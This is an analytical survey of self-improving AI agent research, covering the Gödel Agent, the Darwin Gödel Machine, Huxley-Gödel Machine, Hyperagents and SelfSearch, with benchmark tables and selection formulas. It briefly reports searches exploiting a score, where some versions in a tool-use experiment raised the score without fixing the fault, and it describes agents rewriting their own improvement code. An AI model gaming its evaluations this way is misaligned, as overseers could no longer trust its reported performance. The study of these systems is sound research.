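The Gödel Agent is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the agent relies on its score on the search tasks instead of proofs. That score measures only the task agent, whereas STOP scored each new improver by the programs it produced.

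The agent edits itself through a technique called monkey patching. When a Python program runs, its functions sit in memory, and each function's name points to it. The program can create a new function while it is running and attach the old name to it. Every later call to that name then runs the new code, without a restart or any change to the files on disk. The Gödel Agent can also read the functions and variables in memory, so it can pass its current code to the language model.

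The model starts with four basic actions: reading the agent's code, testing the task agent on the search questions, replacing code, and beginning another round. A decision function sends the model the current code, the latest score and the goal, and the model returns a list of actions for the program to carry out. The decision function is in memory with everything else, so the model can replace it and change how the agent makes its next decisions. The model can also add new actions.

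A running function normally continues with its old code even if that code is rewritten. Yin and colleagues therefore made each round of the improvement procedure end by calling the procedure again by name. If the procedure has been rewritten, the next round uses the new version.

Some human design choices remain in the starting code and the goal prompt, although the aim was to remove them. The prompt tells the model to analyse before acting and suggests techniques such as debates between models and assigned roles, which are among the hand-built methods that Hu and colleagues put into their archive. If an action fails, hand-written code stops the current list of actions and passes the error message to the next round. Without this error handling, the MGSM score dropped from 64.2 to 49.4 percent, and without the planning step it dropped to 50.8 percent, both below the 53.4 percent that ADAS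 reached.

### Scores against ADAS and hand-built agents

GPT-4o rewrote the code and GPT-3.5 answered the questions, as in ADAS. Yin and colleagues copied the scores for ADAS and the hand-built agents from the earlier paper. The table adds the scores that Hu and colleagues obtained with an empty archive.

| Test | Best hand-built agent | ADAS | ADAS, empty archive | Gödel Agent | Gödel Agent, free to choose its model |
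|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

With GPT-3.5, the Gödel Agent beat the standard ADAS result by 11 points on MGSM and by 1.5 points or less on the other tests. Even the MGSM result does not show that an improver that can be changed is better than a fixed one, because ADAS, whose improver is fixed, scored 67.5 percent with an empty archive. The margins of error in both papers account for the sampling of test questions but not for chance differences between runs of the search.

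The Gödel Agent's best program for MGSM is short. It asks GPT-3.5 for five answers, tells it to explain and verify each step and to give a whole number, and takes the most common answer. One of the hand-built agents in the comparison also combines five answers but scored only 28.2 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the request and the format of the answer. In one run, a version that made a single call and asked for a whole number scored 45 percent on the search questions. The hand-built agents may therefore have been weak baselines, which would also affect the gains reported for ADAS.

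Yin and colleagues compared their agent with what they call random sampling, in which they ran the starting program 30 times. Its accuracy stayed at around 30 percent. This rules out luck as the explanation for the agent's rise in accuracy, but it does not test whether retries could explain it, because they never combined the 30 sets of answers by a vote.

The last column of the table gives scores from runs without restrictions. Yin and colleagues attribute these much higher scores mainly to the agent's decision to call stronger models, such as GPT-4o, on some tasks. The agent did no training, and its easiest way to a better score was to use a model that someone else had trained more extensively. We can learn little about scaffold design from this result, but an agent with access to several models can do the same whenever a better one comes out.

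A 30-round search with the Gödel Agent cost about $15, compared with $300 for ADAS. Yin and colleagues attribute the saving to faster progress, because the agent can react to each score and change direction. Most of the $15 paid for the model to reread the growing record of past actions in each round.

### Crashes, setbacks and failed runs

Yin and colleagues ran the process 100 times on MGSM to test its reliability. The score dropped temporarily in 92 runs, and 14 runs ended with a worse agent than they started with. Four runs stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code it needed for further improvement. ADAS cannot fail in this last way, because a bad design only adds a low score to its archive and leaves the improver intact.

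Some intermediate versions were very poor. In one MGSM run, the sixth version no longer used a language model to answer the questions. It searched the text for English words such as "total" or "difference", although the test includes problems in other languages, and added or subtracted the numbers it found. Otherwise it returned zero. By the fourteenth version, the agent was using the model again.

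The same freedom worked well on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its prompt-based method, the agent replaced it with an ordinary program that tries every combination, and accuracy rose to 100 percent. Prompt editing would not have produced this gain, but it depends on a puzzle small enough to solve by exhaustive search. In other runs, where the agent kept using the language model, the largest gains came from checking answers with code, which added more than 10 points, and from trying again with additional data, which added more than 15. When the agent started from weaker methods, it never overtook Tree of Thoughts, a hand-built scaffold from 2023.

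In some of these runs, the agent also changed its improver, adding more detailed error reports, tidier logs and the ability to try several improvements in parallel. These changes are sensible and separate the Gödel Agent from ADAS, but Yin and colleagues did not compare these runs with others in which the improver stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues later made that comparison for the Darwin Gödel Machine, using a fixed improver modelled on ADAS.

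## The Darwin Gödel Machine: evolutionary search on programming benchmarks

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every version that still works and can return to any of them, whereas the Gödel Agent keeps only its current version, so one bad rewrite can end a run. Zhang and colleagues also moved from reasoning tests to programming, so the agent that solves the tasks can also make the changes to its own code.

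The search starts with a single agent, which the researchers kept simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. A short prompt gives the location of the code, a description of the problem and instructions for running the tests. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes all the changes to the agents' code and works on the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's o3-mini works on those from Polyglot.

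### Choosing a parent

Each round takes one agent from the archive, the "parent", and produces a modified copy of it, the "child". The search picks the parent at random, but with unequal odds. If agent *i* has solved a share αᵢ of its test tasks and has *n*ᵢ working children, its weight and its chance of selection are

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

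The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 50 percent. The second starts at 1, falls to a half when the agent has one working child, and falls to a third when it has two. Here is how the formula works for an archive of three agents with made-up scores:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
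| A | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 5.7% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 64.4% |
| C | 50% | 3 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 29.9% |

C has the highest score, but the search picks B more than twice as often because B has no children yet. Once B has a working child, its weight drops to 0.134, close to C's. The search still picks A, a poor agent, about once in 18 rounds.

Weak agents keep a chance of being chosen as parents because they sometimes have strong descendants. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the agents from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but the line later overtook every earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that always chose the highest scorer as the parent. Its best agent scored 39.7 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0 for the full system, and 30.0 percent on Polyglot, compared with 38.0. The Polyglot gap is only four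 tasks out of 50. Two other variants, one with a fixed improver and one without an archive, also scored lower than the full system.

The formula doesn't compare the agents' code, although the researchers describe the archive as a collection of diverse and interesting designs. It measures novelty only by the number of children an agent has, so two nearly identical agents with equal scores and no children are equally likely to be chosen. An agent's score is also only an indirect guide to what its descendants will achieve. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a successor system that instead estimates an agent's potential from its descendants' scores.

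### From a failed task to a new agent

After the search selects a parent, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 receives the parent's source code and the record of a task that the parent failed. This record includes the bug report, the log of the parent's work, the code it submitted, and the hidden tests with their results. The model summarises what happened, lists possible improvements, picks one and writes it up as a feature request for a software engineer.

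The prompt for o1 also includes the researchers' advice that tools should work in any software project, that the agent should be free to decide when to use them, and that its code should contain no loops that might never end. Every request therefore includes some human judgement about how to build a coding agent.

In the main text of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as analysing its own logs and proposing the next feature. According to their appendix, o1 does this instead, because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time. They see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do this itself, but in the experiments the parent only implemented changes that o1 had chosen.

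The parent receives the request as a programming task to change its own source code. One request was for an editor that replaces an exact piece of text and makes no change if that text is missing or occurs more than once. Claude writes the code, often along with tests for the new feature. The edited copy becomes the child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.

Running every child on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would cost too much, so the tests come in stages:

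1. The child attempts ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit code.
2. If it can, it attempts 50 more.
3. If it solves more than 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

Testing on Polyglot has only two stages, and a child agent must solve more than 40 percent of the first ten tasks to be tested on the next 50.

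A new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, however low its score. The search discards the others because they could not produce new agents themselves. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3 percent) met this condition. The other 39 could no longer do their basic job, but each failure used up only one round of the search.

### The parts that stay fixed

An agent can change its prompts, tools and workflow, including the code it uses to edit itself, but not the outer program that picks parents, runs the tests and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite that program too. They left it fixed because searching over search procedures might take exponentially more computation.

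The agent also cannot change the step that produces the feature requests. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, calls this step a bottleneck and presents a system in which it is editable. The step also ties the DGM to programming, because the instructions for o1 concern coding agents. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues applied the original DGM to predicting which research papers a conference would accept, the median test score over five runs was zero. After they rewrote the instructions by hand for that task, the median was 59 percent.

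The weights of all the models also stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but left this for future work because of the computation involved. A weight-based rule could apply to that version.

### Scores after 80 rounds

Each full run lasted 80 rounds and so produced 80 new agents. The table compares the starting agent with the best one found.

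| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset of up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50-task sample used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The researchers compared their agent with OpenHands, a hand-built open-source coding agent. In April 2025 OpenHands was the best open-source entry whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. With the same Claude model, it solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 tasks. The search thus brought a very basic agent to about the level of a good human-built one, but not beyond it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best closed-source agents still scored higher.

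The 200 tasks are also a narrow sample. They come from only three of the benchmark's 12 software projects, and 153 of them come from the web framework Django. An agent could score well partly because the way it works suits Django.

### The changes behind the gains

The best SWE-bench agent differs from the starting agent by six changes, which the search made in this order:

1. The agent checks its own answer. If its code change is empty or affects only test files, it starts again, with at most three attempts in all.
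2. It can view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.
3. It can replace one exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.
4. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent summarises the older part and continues.
5. It uses its three attempts to produce several solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model choose among them.
6. Each new attempt sees the earlier solutions and their test results. The agent now picks the solution with the best test score, and the model chooses only when there is a tie.

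Retrying after an empty answer, producing several solutions and learning from earlier attempts are all test-time scaling, because they give the agent more attempts at the same task. The viewing and editing tools and the summaries instead help the agent within a single attempt.

In this line of descent, the first agent with the text-replacement tool, number 24 in the archive, scored 40.5 percent. It retried only if its answer was empty or changed only tests. About two-thirds of the rise from 20.0 to 50.0 percent therefore came before the agent began to compare several solutions. This suggests that better tools helped more than extra attempts on this benchmark, though the evidence is a single line of descent with noisy scores.

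The way an idea is implemented can matter as much as the idea itself. Agent 6 also had a new tool for small edits, but it added settings to the old editing command, whereas agent 24 replaced the command. Agent 6 scored only 23.3 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because agent 24 could already view selected lines, while agent 6 started from the original editor. Even so, agent 24's version of the tool seems to have been much easier for the model to use.

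The best Polyglot agent relies more on repeated attempts. Two of its four changes gave the file editor commands to view selected lines, replace text, insert text and undo an edit. The other two let the agent make up to three attempts, run tests after each, and start the next attempt with a report on what failed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent never sees results from the benchmark's hidden tests. It keeps an attempt that passes the tests it can run, or the last attempt if none does.

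### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

To see whether the improvements depend on a particular model, the researchers put other models into the starting agent and the best agent without changing either scaffold.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
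| Polyglot, full benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The largest gain in the paper was on SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the search had never used. It also shows how poor the starting scaffold was. With that scaffold, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored between 19 and 23 percent. With the rewritten scaffold, they scored 33.0, 50.0 and 59.5 percent respectively. The original scaffold apparently held all three models back and hid the differences between them, and a better one would have left less to gain.

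The Polyglot agent hardly transferred at all. Its advantage with the two Claude models was a little over one percentage point, or about three tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues still cite these results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes the improvements as "fundamental and broadly transferable". Only the SWE-bench results support this description. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 32.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly more than the 30.7 percent that the evolved agent reached with o3-mini after the whole search.

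Transfer between the benchmarks was also uneven. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. That is nearly as good as the agent from the Polyglot search, even though the SWE-bench search included no Polyglot tasks. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. One likely reason is that SWE-bench tasks often require changes across several files, while Polyglot tasks usually require writing one file from scratch.

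In the last transfer test, the researchers ran a search using only Python tasks from Polyglot, then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did about as well there as an agent from a search on all the languages, and clearly better than the starting agent. It also beat Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had tested it against Polyglot for more than a year. The agent from the Python-only search did specialise somewhat, with slightly higher scores on Python and lower ones elsewhere.

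### Time and cost

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, far more than the earlier searches on reasoning tests, which used much shorter tasks. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $350, while testing one on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5.

At $350 for 60 tasks, $22,000 would pay for almost 3,800 attempts, or about 19 at each of the 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not report how well the starting agent would do with that many attempts and a way to choose among them. Later studies made this comparison for other scaffold searches. The search is a one-time expense, but the best agents also cost more to run than the starting agent, partly because they have built-in retries.

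The researchers defend the cost by pointing out that the expert engineers companies employ to build coding agents are expensive too. They also expect such searches to become cheaper as models improve and computing costs fall. Some later systems do without a long search beforehand. Live-SWE-agent, for instance, rewrites its own tools while working on a task, according to Ren and colleagues.

### Noise and the choice of the best agent

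An agent's score varies from one test to the next, and the choice of tasks adds uncertainty. The 95 percent margin of error is about 7 points either way for a score of 50 percent on 200 tasks, and about 13 points for a score of 38 percent on 50 tasks. Noise on this scale cannot explain a rise from 20 to 50 percent, but it could easily explain the one-point gap between the best SWE-bench agent and OpenHands, or the eight-point gap on Polyglot between the full system and the variant that always picked the highest scorer.

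Picking the highest-scoring of many agents also biases the winning score upward. Suppose that 40 agents each had a 40 percent chance of solving any given task. If each were tested on 60 tasks, the highest score would average about 54 percent. The real effect is smaller because agents succeed almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others, which leaves less room for luck, but the winner's score is still likely to be too high.

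The third stage of testing reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The 200 tasks include the 60 that qualified the agent for the larger test, so a lucky result on those 60 still counts. Zhang and colleagues reported no score on the other 300 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which would have served as a held-out test.

Such a test would also have been useful because o1 saw the hidden tests when it wrote its feature requests, so information about the answers could have reached the agents' code. The researchers inspected the changes by hand and found no solutions written into the code, and the gain on Polyglot suggests that the SWE-bench agent's improvement did not come only from answers to particular tasks. Such searches can still exploit a score. In a side experiment on false claims of tool use, some versions raised the score without fixing the fault.

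The Polyglot results give a better idea of how large the bias is. The best agent solved 19 of the 50 sample tasks and about 69 of the 225 in the full benchmark. If it solved the same 19 in both tests, it solved about 50 of the remaining 175, or 29 percent. By the same calculation, the starting agent solved about 14 percent of them. The gain was therefore about 14 points on tasks that were mostly new to the search, compared with 24 points on the sample. The search did produce a better agent, but the sample considerably overstated the improvement.

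Repeating the search is the other way to check for luck. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times and got an average score of 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These scores are presumably from the 50-task sample, so they show that the search reliably finds agents that do well on those tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how the agents do on others. The SWE-bench results come from a single run, probably because runs are expensive.

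In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues report five more runs of a closely related system, with the same number of rounds and the same Polyglot tasks. The median score on the sample rose from 14.0 to 34.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30.0 to 38.0 for the final score. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, with an interval of 23.1 to 28.0. The runs do not strictly replicate the DGM, because this system can also edit the step that writes the requests, but they make it unlikely that the original Polyglot gain was due to chance.

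### The figures beside the models of 2026

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and the scores are no longer impressive. The scores are also hard to compare with current results, since OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and Epoch AI considers the benchmark flawed. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models do well on coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, but expect harder problems to still require other components, such as external memory and parallel work on a task, because a model cannot incorporate them.

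The method still improved a much stronger agent in the 2026 comparison by Ren, Rong and colleagues on SWE-bench Pro. Before any rewriting, that agent solved a larger share of the tasks than the best DGM agent of 2025 did on the older benchmark.

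## Experiments on whether a better agent is also a better improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores rose over 80 rounds, but this doesn't show that it became better at improving agents. An improver that never changes can also produce better and better agents, at least until it runs out of useful ideas. Good's intelligence explosion needs gains that make later gains easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls this positive recursive gain, meaning that the new version can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Each version's improvement is measured from its own starting level, because a version that starts closer to a fixed target score can reach it more easily without being a better improver.

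*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test whether a better agent is also a better improver. Researchers can run a whole search twice, once with an improver that changes and once with the improver fixed at its first version. Or they can give an early and a late improver the same agent to improve and compare the results. Comparing the two searches shows whether letting the improver change helps, but it does not isolate the improver's skill, because the searches soon produce different agents to work on.

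### Fixing the improver in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues ran a variant of the DGM in which the starting agent made every change, no matter which agent the search picked as the parent. Children still inherited their parent's code, so better ways of solving tasks could accumulate, but a child's new editing tool couldn't help make later edits. In another variant, the agents edited themselves, but the search kept no archive and always continued from the latest working version.

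| Version | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot sample | Share of new agents that worked (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

With the fixed improver, the best score rose in the early rounds but soon levelled off. Without the archive, the agent made very little progress, because any bad rewrite became the basis for every later version.

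With a fixed improver, the agents still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so roughly 60 percent of the gain did not depend on the improver changing. The archive, which people designed and the agents could not edit, made a bigger difference than changing the improver did.

Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full system's Polyglot search, and its results varied little. The fixed improver scored well below them, so the difference is probably real, but nobody knows how much searches with a fixed improver vary. Another reason for caution is that the variant that always picked the highest scorer as the parent scored about the same as the fixed improver on both benchmarks, even though its improver could change. Changing the rule for choosing parents therefore lowered scores about as much as keeping the improver fixed.

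The share of working agents is closer to a direct measure of skill at self-editing. It fell from about half to a third when the starting agent made all the changes, which also left the search with fewer candidates to choose from. But the share was just as low when agents edited themselves without the archive, so an improver that can change doesn't always get better.

The starting agent's crude file editor may explain much of the effect, because overwriting whole files becomes harder as an agent's code grows. Once an agent could replace a single line, it could also modify itself more safely. This made it a better improver, but an agent can make that gain only once. Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed improver that had a good editor from the beginning, which would have been a stronger comparison. Each of the two variants also cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, less than half as much as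 the full run, so the full run's budget would have paid for two searches with a fixed improver.

The variant that always picks the highest scorer imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison developed at about the same time as the DGM. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent so far becomes the improver. One of its sub-agents studies the archive and proposes a change, another writes the code, and a separate step verifies the result. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that the agent's score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 to 53 percent. The design assumes that the best problem solver is also the best improver, and a rising score does not test that assumption.

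### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that a better agent is also a better improver. The paper reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement, which it calls "metaproductivity". An agent that retries every task three times, for instance, could score well without being any better at editing code. An agent with a mediocre score could also have clean code that its descendants can easily extend.

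The paper proposes an alternative measure, clade metaproductivity, which combines the benchmark results of an agent's descendants to show how promising its line is. In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could reproduce the behaviour of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, whose proofs also had to account for what later rewrites would achieve. A real system can only estimate the value from the descendants it has already tested.

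Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the formulas for this estimate. Let *C*(*a*) be agent *a* with all its descendants, and let *n*ₛ and *n*_f be the numbers of tasks that an agent has solved and failed. The totals for the clade are

$$n_s^C(a) = \sum_{a' \in C(a)} n_s(a'), \qquad n_f^C(a) = \sum_{a' \in C(a)} n_f(a')$$

To choose a parent, the system uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing a promising option against a little-tested one. It draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

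$$\pi_a^C \sim \text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1 + n_s^C(a)),\; \kappa(1 + n_f^C(a))\big)$$

and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws cluster around the clade's success rate, and they spread more widely when the clade has few results. A little-tested line therefore gets an occasional chance. The constant κ controls how wide the spread is.

At each step, the system also decides whether to create a new agent or run an existing one on one more task. It creates an agent when *N*^α is at least the number of agents in the tree, where *N* is the number of task results so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, for example, 100 results allow about 16 agents. It chooses which agent to test next using the same kind of draw, but based on each agent's own results.

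A made-up example shows how a weaker parent can have the better lineage. Each agent has attempted ten tasks, and κ is 1.

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 30 |
| Parent B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 17 of 30 |

A is the better agent by its own score. Both parents have two working children, so only their scores affect the DGM's choice between them, and its formula picks A about 73 percent of the time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws from Beta(13, 19) for A and Beta(18, 14) for B, which have means of 0.41 and 0.56. B gets the higher draw about 90 percent of the time. If the Huxley-Gödel Machine used only the parents' own results, A would get the higher draw about 80 percent of the time.

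B's record still does not prove that B is a good improver. In this kind of search, each agent edits a copy of itself, so B's children may do well because B edits skilfully or because B's code was a good base to build on. The difference doesn't matter for choosing the next parent, but it does matter for whether improvements compound. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also proposes judging improvers by their descendants, but requires that the improvers start from the same agents and have the same resources.

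### How well a parent's score predicts its children's

Darzi and colleagues provide some independent evidence. For each search, they created 96 edited scaffolds and tried to predict each one's score from its parent's score and eight numbers describing the edit. On edits not used to fit the formula, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.18 to 0.34, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. Better parents tended to have better children, but only weakly. Measurement noise explains part of this weakness, since each new agent attempted only 16 tasks, four times each.

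They also compared two rules for choosing which agent to expand, one based on the parent's own score and the other taken from the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Both rules had the same number of test runs, and each search ran 12 times. On held-out tasks from two programming benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, the Huxley-Gödel rule did better in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. But the parent-score rule used about two-thirds or more of its test runs on the 96 trial edits and then added only 24 agents, while the Huxley-Gödel rule added 144 or 176. The result fits the claim that descendants are a better guide than the parent's own score, but the larger number of candidates could also explain it.

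In the Mendel Gödel Machine, Liu and colleagues kept the Huxley-Gödel selection rule but changed the evidence an agent sees when it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent the record of a single failed task. The new system can also show the agent's work on two different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. It can also show how an agent from another line handled the same task, so that the agent that failed can adopt what worked. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. The same scaffold scored 96.9 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

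These scores are far above the DGM's, but the models are also newer. People, not the agents, designed the better way of making changes. The paper's mathematical model also does not assume compounding, since an editor that has found a real fault repairs it with a fixed probability *s*, however good the agent has become.

### Hyperagents and an editable improver

The DGM could not edit the step that decides what to change. In *Hyperagents* (March 2026), Zhang and colleagues combined the task agent and the improver in one program and let the improver rewrite any part of it, including itself. The rules for choosing parents and running tests stayed fixed in the main experiments, as did the language models' weights.

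Besides Polyglot, the researchers used three kinds of task. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robotics task, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. The robot had to walk forward in the search tasks and raise its body as high as possible in the held-out task. In the last task, kept for a later test, the agent grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems and tries to match the grades of human experts.

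A single 100-round search covered both paper review and robotics, and the researchers ran each version five times. The table shows median scores on held-out tasks, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
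| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The full system significantly outperformed the fixed improver on both tasks, and this evidence is stronger than the DGM's because it comes from repeated runs and held-out tests. However, most of the 71-point gap on paper review came from an early fix to the format of the agent's answers, and only the rest came from better judgement about papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, whereas tossing a coin and answering in the right format would have scored about half. The fixed improver usually failed to correct the format. This was made harder by a rule that an agent that failed the short trial in one domain received no full test in either.

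The hand-adapted DGM, shown in the last row of the table, did not score significantly differently from the full system. The editable improver seems to have replaced the manual adaptation without clearly surpassing it.

### Moving an evolved improver to a new task

For the most direct test, Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics and used them on mathematics grading. Their measure, improvement@k, is the gain that an improver *M* can produce from a starting agent *A*:

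$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = S(A_k^{*}) - S(A)$$

*S* is the score on held-out tasks. *M* makes up to *k* new agents from *A* and its descendants, and *A*ₖ is the one that does best on a separate validation set. *M* stays fixed, so the measure covers only its ability to improve task agents. For each of the five earlier runs, the researchers chose the improver whose descendants had improved most, and they allowed 50 rounds.

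| Improver | Task agent at the start | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Starting from the same original task agent, the evolved improver gained 0.620 and the original improver gained nothing, so almost all of the benefit came from the improver. Improvers from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing when the researchers moved them to mathematics grading, which suggests that what they had learned was specific to their old tasks.

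One evolved improver had added code to record every agent's scores and calculate whether recent versions were getting better, along with a memory for conclusions and plans. During a paper-review run, it wrote in this memory that version 55 was accurate but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that it planned to combine them. It later recorded that the next attempt had overcorrected and accepted 94 percent of papers. Notes like these are useful for improving almost any agent, so it makes sense that they transferred.

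Here too the starting agent scored zero because of its output format, so the test mainly shows that the evolved improvers could get a new task working when the original could not. Both improvers had 50 rounds, but *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that equal numbers of generations can use unequal resources when some agents take longer to run. The comparison should also include the resources used to develop the evolved improver, which had already been through as many as 100 rounds on other tasks. That earlier work is worthwhile only if people use the improver again.

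To test whether the advantage keeps growing, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, with the improver free to change. It reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) starting from the evolved agents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) starting from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved improvers had already reached 0.630 in the 50-round test without changing at all, so they got to a good score sooner, but the additional rounds and the freedom to rewrite themselves added almost nothing. The researchers point out that gains become harder at higher scores, and the task may have been close to its ceiling, since a hand-built grader scored 0.670.

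### SelfSearch and the fixed improver with newer models

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) repeated the fixed-improver test with models from 2026. Its starting agent is a modified version of the DGM's. In each generation, the agent reads detailed records of earlier attempts at self-editing, changes its own code, and hands over to the new version. The agents see no benchmark tasks or scores during the search. Two lines of agents develop side by side for ten generations and can read each other's records. The "capability" line looks for missing tools, and the "adaptive" line works on how the agent changes its approach when something fails.

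In one search, GPT-5.6 Sol edited the agents and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna solved the tasks. The other search used DeepSeek V4 Pro to edit the agents and V4 Flash to solve the tasks. In the fixed-improver variant, the starting agent made every edit but still read the records. The table shows results on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Version | GPT: capability | GPT: adaptive | GPT: average | DeepSeek: capability | DeepSeek: adaptive | DeepSeek: average |
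|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| No records | 75.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Fixed improver | 73.3% | 75.8% | 74.6% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Full system | 77.5% | 75.0% | 76.2% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

Across both lines, holding the improver fixed lowered the score by 1.7 points with GPT (four tasks out of 240) and 2.9 points with DeepSeek (seven tasks). In the adaptive GPT line alone, the fixed improver solved one more task out of 120 than the full system. Yang and colleagues ran only one search per setting, so differences this small could easily be chance, and they call for tests across independent searches. They also ran this comparison only on SWE-bench Verified, where the GPT agents had gained little. The capability agent had gained 11 points with GPT on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a fixed-improver test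 there would have told us more.

The effect is much smaller than the 10 or 11 points in the DGM. This may be because newer models can edit code well even with crude tools, so a better scaffold helps less with self-modification. The two systems also differ in other ways, including the number of rounds and the use of scores during the search.

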